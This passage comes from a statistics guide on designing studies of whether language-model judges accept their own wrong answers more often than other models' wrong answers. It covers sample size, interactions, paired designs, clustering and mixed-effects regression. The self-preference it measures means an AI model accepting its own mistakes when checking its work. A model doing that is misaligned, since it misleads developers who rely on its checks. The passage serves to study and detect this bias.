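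People can still save work by using the grader to find likely errors. They could check all 130 answers marked wrong and keep the 85 that really are. This would remove the right answers from those cells, but it would miss the 15 wrong answers that the grader marked right. If the judge accepted all 15, its measured acceptance of wrong answers would be 53%, still too low. Finding the missed answers would take many more checks, since a random 100 of the 870 answers marked right would contain fewer than two of them on average.

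## Sample size and regression analysis

Finding and grading wrong answers often takes more resources than any other part of testing self-judgment, so researchers should work out in advance how many they need. The number depends on the research question. A typical question is whether a model rejects its own wrong answers less often in history than in arithmetic.

### Wrong answers needed to compare two domains

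Researchers usually aim for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a stated size. The usual significance level is 5%, which means that the test would still report a difference 5% of the time if there were none. If the judge's true rejection rates in the two domains are $p_1$ and $p_2$, each domain needs about

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

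wrong answers. Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for the 5% level and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power. This is the general formula in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, with $p(1-p)$ as the variance of a yes-or-no verdict. For rates of 60% and 70%, it gives $7.85 \times 0.45 / 0.01 = 353$. A version in *Statistical primer*, another guide for medical researchers, averages the two rates in one of its terms and gives 356.

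| True rejection rates | Wrong answers per domain | Questions per domain at 90% accuracy | Questions per domain at 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 | 900 | 4,500 |
| 60% and 70% | 355 | 3,550 | 17,750 |
| 65% and 70% | 1,370 | 13,700 | 68,500 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the required sample. The 40-cell design described earlier collects 50 wrong answers per domain in each of two formats. Even if all 100 answers per domain were independent, a comparison of two domains would have only 32% power to detect a difference between 60% and 70%. It could reliably detect only differences of about 19 points or more.

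### Exaggerated significant effects

A small study that finds a significant difference will probably overstate it. With 50 wrong answers per domain and true rates of 60% and 70%, the standard error of the difference is 9.5 points and the power is 18%. A difference has to reach 18.6 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the true difference of 10 points, and the average such result would be about 24 points. With 20 wrong answers per domain, about 4% of the significant results would point in the wrong direction.

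An exaggerated estimate can also make later studies too small. A researcher who accepted the 24-point estimate would plan a follow-up with about 62 wrong answers per domain, which would give the study 22% power to detect the real difference.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, showed that such small studies were common in language research. On MRPC, a 1,725-item test in the GLUE language-understanding benchmark, a new model had to beat the best existing one by about 1.62 points for a comparison to have 80% power. Papers that claimed a new record on MRPC reported an average improvement of 0.63 points over their baselines. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons they examined across GLUE and a reading-comprehension test would have had adequate power.

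Human evaluations of models' output were also small. In the papers that Card and colleagues surveyed from a 2019 conference, 69% of these experiments used 100 items or fewer. Assuming typical variation between raters and items, the researchers found that an experiment with three raters and 100 items could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more. The same calculations apply to a domain with 50 wrong answers today, even though the models they studied are obsolete.

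### Interactions need larger samples

Suppose a judge rejects 60% of its own wrong answers and 70% of other models' wrong answers, so authorship makes a difference of 10 points. If that difference is larger in history than in arithmetic, there is an interaction between authorship and domain.

If the researcher spreads $N$ wrong answers evenly over the four combinations, the main effect of authorship compares two groups of $N/2$. The interaction combines the averages of four groups of $N/4$. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of a single verdict, the standard errors are

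$$\text{main effect: } \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}, \qquad \text{interaction: } \sqrt{\frac{4\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}$$

The interaction's standard error is twice that of the main effect, so detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times the sample. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, argues that most interactions are smaller than the main effect. An interaction half that size takes 16 times the sample. The table applies this to an average authorship effect of 10 points.

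| Effect in arithmetic | Effect in history | Interaction | Total wrong answers for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 points | 12.5 points | 5 points | 11,360 |
| 5 points | 15 points | 10 points | 2,840 |
| 0 points | 20 points | 20 points | 710 |

Detecting the main effect alone would require a sample of 710. A study of that size would have only 10% power to detect the 5-point interaction in the first row, and Gelman calculates that significant estimates at that power are on average more than three times too large. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of the medical literature, quotes the statistician Byar's result that the estimate of an interaction among three variables has 16 times the variance of the estimate of a main effect.

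Researchers sometimes avoid these sample sizes by testing each domain separately. If authorship has a significant effect in history but not in arithmetic, they conclude that the effect differs between domains. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this as one reason so many studies appear to find interactions. Suppose the effect is 12 points in history and 6 in arithmetic, each with a standard error of 5. Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 6 points with a standard error of 7.1, so the interaction is not significant.

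Unequal groups increase the required sample further. Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power*, give the variance of an interaction when one variable is evenly split and the other has a share $p$ in one group:

$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{p(1-p)N}$$

In a test of whether authorship matters more for wrong answers than for right ones, $p$ is the share of answers that are wrong. If 10% are wrong, the study needs 2.8 times as many judgments as it would with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, assuming verdicts vary equally in both groups. A researcher who plans for 20% wrong answers but finds only 10% would have about 56% power instead of 80%. In simulations, Reichmann and colleagues kept power at 80% by fixing the size of each group in advance. Collecting answers until each cell has 50 wrong ones has the same effect.

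### Paired comparisons

Showing the judge the same answers under both conditions can greatly reduce the sample. If the two sets of verdicts have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average difference over $n$ answers is

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{n}$$

Suppose a judge rejects 60% of wrong answers when the prompt lists "correct" first and 70% when it lists "incorrect" first. If the judge grades each answer once under each order, and the two verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, detecting the difference takes about 177 wrong answers. If it grades each answer only once, with either order, detecting the difference takes 710.

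McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the answers on which the two verdicts differ. If the judge rejects 30 answers only in the second order and 12 only in the first, the statistic is $(30-12)^2/(30+12) = 7.7$, above the 3.84 required for significance at the 5% level.

Miller recommends pairing whenever two models answer the same questions. In his worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions if the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5. The correct number is 727, because his formula gives a variance of 1/12 for the differences, not the printed 1/9, so pairing helps more than the example suggests.

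Researchers can't pair answers when they compare domains, because no question belongs to both history and arithmetic. They can pair answers across formats, label orders and prompts, or compare the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, as Roytburg and colleagues did. Pairing also reduces the number of answers needed to study some interactions with domain. To detect a 10-point difference between domains in the effect of label order, a researcher would need about 710 answers graded twice, once in each order, instead of 2,840 graded once.

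### Repeated answers and related questions

When wrong answers are scarce, a researcher might sample several answers to each question. But a model that makes a mistake once will often repeat it, and the judge will probably give the same verdict. If each question has $m$ answers and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of $\rho$, then $N$ judgments are equivalent to $N/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones, the same formula that gives the effective number of judges in a panel. With five answers to each of 200 questions and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 judgments are equivalent to about 333 independent ones. An unlimited number of answers to those 200 questions would be equivalent to only 400. Treating the 1,000 judgments as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of 1.7, and a test at the 5% level would find a difference about 26% of the time when none exists.

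Different questions can also be related, for example when they share a reading passage. Miller calculated the standard error of Anthropic models' scores with and without a correction for such clusters.

| Test set | What the questions share | Uncorrected standard error | Corrected standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
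| MGSM | The same question in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

DROP has 9,622 questions, but its ratio of 3.05 means that they provided about as much information as 1,030 independent questions. RACE-H also has several questions per passage, yet its ratio is close to 1, so researchers have to measure the correlation in their own data.

Clustering reduces precision when every item in a cluster belongs to the same condition, as when all the questions about a history passage are history questions. If each cluster contains both conditions, the researcher can compare them within clusters, and the correlation between items then improves precision, as it does in pairing.

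### Testing many domains

Ten domains make 45 pairs. If the judge behaves identically in all ten, and each domain has the same number of wrong answers, testing every pair at the 5% level will produce at least one false difference about 63% of the time.

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of any false positive by dividing the 5% level by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict. With 45 tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Both methods reduce power. With the Bonferroni correction for 45 tests, detecting a difference between 60% and 70% takes about 760 wrong answers per domain instead of 355. A researcher who cares about one pair of domains can avoid this loss of power by naming that pair before seeing the data. Another option is to estimate all the domains together in a model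 that shrinks the estimates towards their average.

Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which differences in a published ranking are statistically significant. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduces a software package for comparing evaluation results and applies it to a table of nine models' MMLU scores. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were significant before Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, but not after it.

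The three gaps may still be real. Chandrahas had only the models' total scores and therefore couldn't pair their answers. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, had the individual answers of six models to 1,497 questions, and pairing reduced the standard error of a difference from about 1.6 points to 1.3. A similar reduction would make all three MMLU gaps significant even after correction. With pairing, five of the 15 gaps in the six-model study were significant before correction and three after it.

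### A mixed-effects logistic regression

Tests of one variable at a time don't use all the data from a design that varies correctness, authorship, format and label order together. A regression can estimate their effects jointly, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did for numerical scores. For a yes-or-no verdict, the usual choice is logistic regression, which models the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. If $P_i$ is the probability that the judge calls answer $i$ "correct", then

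$$\log\frac{P_i}{1-P_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_i + \beta_2 S_i + \beta_3 C_i S_i + \beta_4 T_i + \beta_5 L_i + u_{d(i)} + v_{q(i)}$$

$C_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $S_i$ is 1 if the judge wrote it and 0 if another model did. $T_i$ is ½ for short answers and −½ for multiple choice. $L_i$ is ½ if the prompt lists "correct" first and −½ if second. The last two terms adjust for the answer's domain and question.

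The model is "mixed" because it combines fixed effects, the $\beta$ coefficients, with random effects, $u$ and $v$. The regression treats each domain's $u$ and each question's $v$ as draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero, and estimates how widely they vary.

To help interpret the coefficients, the table below shows the share of answers that a hypothetical judge calls "correct". These figures ignore differences between domains and questions.

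| | Another model's answers | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 30% | 40% |
| Right answers | 90% | 95% |

- $\beta_0 = -0.85$ is the log-odds that the judge accepts another model's wrong answer, averaged over formats and label orders. It corresponds to 30%.
- $\beta_1 = 3.04$ is how much more readily the judge accepts another model's answer when it is right. A judge that couldn't tell right from wrong would have a value of 0.
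- $\beta_2 = 0.44$ is the extra acceptance of the judge's own wrong answers. It multiplies the odds by $e^{0.44} = 1.56$ and is the coefficient closest to harmful self-preference.
- $\beta_3 = 0.31$ is how much the effect of authorship changes when the answer is right. For right answers, the effect is $\beta_2 + \beta_3 = 0.75$.
- $\beta_4$ is the judge's extra readiness to accept short answers.
- $\beta_5$ is its extra readiness to say "correct" when that word comes first.
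- $u_d$ is its extra leniency in domain $d$, and $v_q$ is its extra leniency on answers to question $q$.

Because $S_i$ and $C_i$ are coded as 0 and 1, $\beta_2$ is the effect of authorship for wrong answers only. Coding both as −½ and ½ would make $\beta_2$ the average of the effects for right and wrong answers.

The interaction coefficient $\beta_3$ is positive even though authorship adds 10 percentage points for wrong answers and only 5 for right ones. This happens because logistic regression measures effects in log odds. Moving from 90% to 95% more than doubles the odds of acceptance, whereas moving from 30% to 40% multiplies them by 1.56. Data Colada describes the general problem that an interaction's sign in a logistic regression can differ from its sign in probabilities. A researcher can avoid misreading the interaction by choosing the scale in advance and reporting the predicted acceptance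 rates for all four combinations of authorship and correctness.

In this form, the regression can't be used to answer the original question about domains, because the term $u_d$ raises or lowers acceptance of right and wrong answers together. It measures the judge's leniency in a domain, not how well the judge detects mistakes there. Adding a term $w_d C_i$ lets the two vary separately. Then $u_d$ is the domain's effect on acceptance of wrong answers, and $u_d + w_d$ is its effect on acceptance of right ones. Five domains are too few to estimate well how much domains vary in general, so a researcher interested in those particular five could give each its own fixed coefficient.

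### What the random effects contribute

Judgments of answers to the same question are correlated, but the regression treats them as unrelated unless it includes a random effect for each question. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a regression with a random effect only for subject category, and the standard error of a difference between two models was 1.57 points. Adding a random effect for each question reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from paired tests.

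Random-effects estimates can also be wrong without an obvious sign. In one simulation with weakly related yes-or-no scores, the software estimated zero variation at both levels, although Mandujano Reyes had built variation into the data. An estimate of zero therefore does not prove that the questions in a cluster are unrelated.

The regression assumes that a question's effect is unrelated to the other variables, which is doubtful here. Hard questions produce more wrong answers, and those answers may be harder to reject. One remedy is to add a measure of each question's difficulty to the regression, such as the share of other models that answered it correctly. Comparing only answers to the same question is safer but discards questions with only one kind of answer.

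$\beta_2$ describes the effect on a given question, while a table of acceptance rates averages over easy and hard questions, which makes the effect look smaller on the log-odds scale. If questions vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds, a log-odds gap of 0.44 between the overall rates corresponds to a $\beta_2$ of about 0.59. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026), which used mixed models to analyse test results in teaching, diet and caregiving, found standard deviations from 0.78 to 1.58 between groups of related items. A coefficient from one study is therefore not directly comparable with the overall rates in another.

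NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 announcement of a guide to these methods, describes their use on results from 22 language models and three benchmarks. Mixed models gave accuracy estimates similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. They also separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models scored about 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about logical fallacies and one about data in tables, but were less consistent on individual questions about fallacies. NIST notes that the extra precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which researchers can check against the data.

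There is no simple sample-size formula for a regression this complex, but researchers can estimate its power by simulation, as Card and colleagues recommend:

1. Choose plausible values for the coefficients and for the variation between questions and domains, using earlier data where possible.
2. Generate an artificial set of verdicts of the planned size.
3. Fit the regression and check whether the coefficient of interest is significant and has the right sign.
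4. Repeat this about 1,000 times. The power is the share of repetitions that succeed.

Running the simulation for several plausible effect sizes is better than relying on one from a pilot, which may be exaggerated.

### Correlated predictors

Regression can separate two variables that partly overlap, but at a cost. If the other predictors account for a share $R^2$ of the variation in one predictor, they multiply the variance of its coefficient by the variance inflation factor,

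$$\frac{1}{1-R^2}$$

The variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, is exact for ordinary linear regression and approximate for logistic regression. With only two predictors, $R^2$ is the square of their correlation. A correlation of 0.5 multiplies the variance of each coefficient estimate by about 1.3, a correlation of 0.9 by about 5.3, and a correlation of 0.99 by about 50. At a correlation of 1, the factor is infinite and the predictors are completely aliased, so the regression cannot separate their effects.

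Suppose 95% of the wrong answers in history are short answers and 95% of those in arithmetic are multiple choice. With equal numbers from each domain, domain and format have a correlation of 0.9. Estimating their separate effects then takes 5.3 times as many judgments as in a balanced design, or about 1,870 wrong answers per domain instead of 355. At 90% accuracy, getting that many wrong answers takes 18,700 questions per domain. Almost all the information about the separate effects comes from the 5% of wrong answers in each domain's less common format, so adding multiple-choice history questions and short-answer arithmetic questions takes far fewer questions than enlarging the whole set.

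Leaving format out of the regression would narrow the interval but center it on the wrong value. If domain had no effect and format changed the rejection rate by 20 points, a regression without format would attribute 18 points to domain.

### Empty cells and separation

An empty cell causes the same problem as the lack of overlap in perplexity. For example, a sample may contain none of the judge's own wrong answers to multiple-choice arithmetic questions. The regression above will still predict a rate for that cell, but only by extrapolating from the others. If the researcher adds a term that lets the effect differ in that cell, the regression can't estimate the term.

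Separation occurs when a cell contains data but all its verdicts are the same. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all its right answers in the riddle study. The log-odds of a 100% rate are infinite, so a coefficient in the regression grows without limit. The software stops at some large number, often with a very large standard error. The usual test divides the coefficient by that standard error, which gives a result near zero, so it can miss an obvious effect.

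If the judge accepts all 50 correct answers in a cell, the Wilson interval for its acceptance rate runs from 93% to 100%. On the log-odds scale, this is 2.6 to infinity, so the data set no upper limit.

A common remedy is Firth's method, which adds a penalty that keeps coefficients finite. In a simple case like this one, it is equivalent to adding half an acceptance and half a rejection to the cell, which gives log-odds of $\log(50.5/0.5) = 4.6$, or a rate of 99%. A Bayesian fit has a similar effect if its prior makes extremely large coefficients unlikely. The UK's AI Security Institute has released a Bayesian framework, HiBayES, for evaluation data with repeated answers nested in questions and domains.

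These methods make the estimate usable, but its exact value depends on the penalty or prior. Refitting the regression with a weaker and a stronger prior shows how much. A Bayesian fit also returns an estimate for an empty cell, but that estimate comes entirely from the prior and the other cells.

### Adjusting for consequences of authorship

Adding variables to the regression doesn't always improve the estimate. Some variables may be consequences of authorship, and adjusting for them can remove the effect the researcher wants to measure.

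Suppose a judge accepts 50% of wrong answers in its preferred style and 30% of the rest, whoever wrote them. If 80% of its own wrong answers and 30% of other models' wrong answers have that style, it accepts

$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 46\%$$

of its own and 36% of the others'. A regression without style would find an authorship effect of 10 points, and one with style would find none. Both results are correct. The first shows how much more often the judge accepts its own mistakes, which matters to a developer who uses a model to check its own work. The second shows that style explains the difference. Reporting only the second could lead the developer to think that the judge treats its own mistakes like anyone else's.

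Correctness also depends partly on which model wrote the answer, since better models write more correct answers. Researchers still need to adjust for it because self-preference means favouring one's own answers more than their quality warrants. A judge that favours its own answers for their length, style or perplexity is still showing self-preference, so these variables belong in a second regression, used to investigate the reasons for it.

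Adjusting for a consequence can also create a new bias. Suppose the judge writes long answers to every question, while other models write long answers only to hard ones. A comparison of long answers would then include the judge's answers to easy questions but not the other models'. If mistakes are harder to spot on hard questions, the judge will reject its own long wrong answers more often than other models', even if it has no preference. Comparing only answers to the same question would remove this bias.
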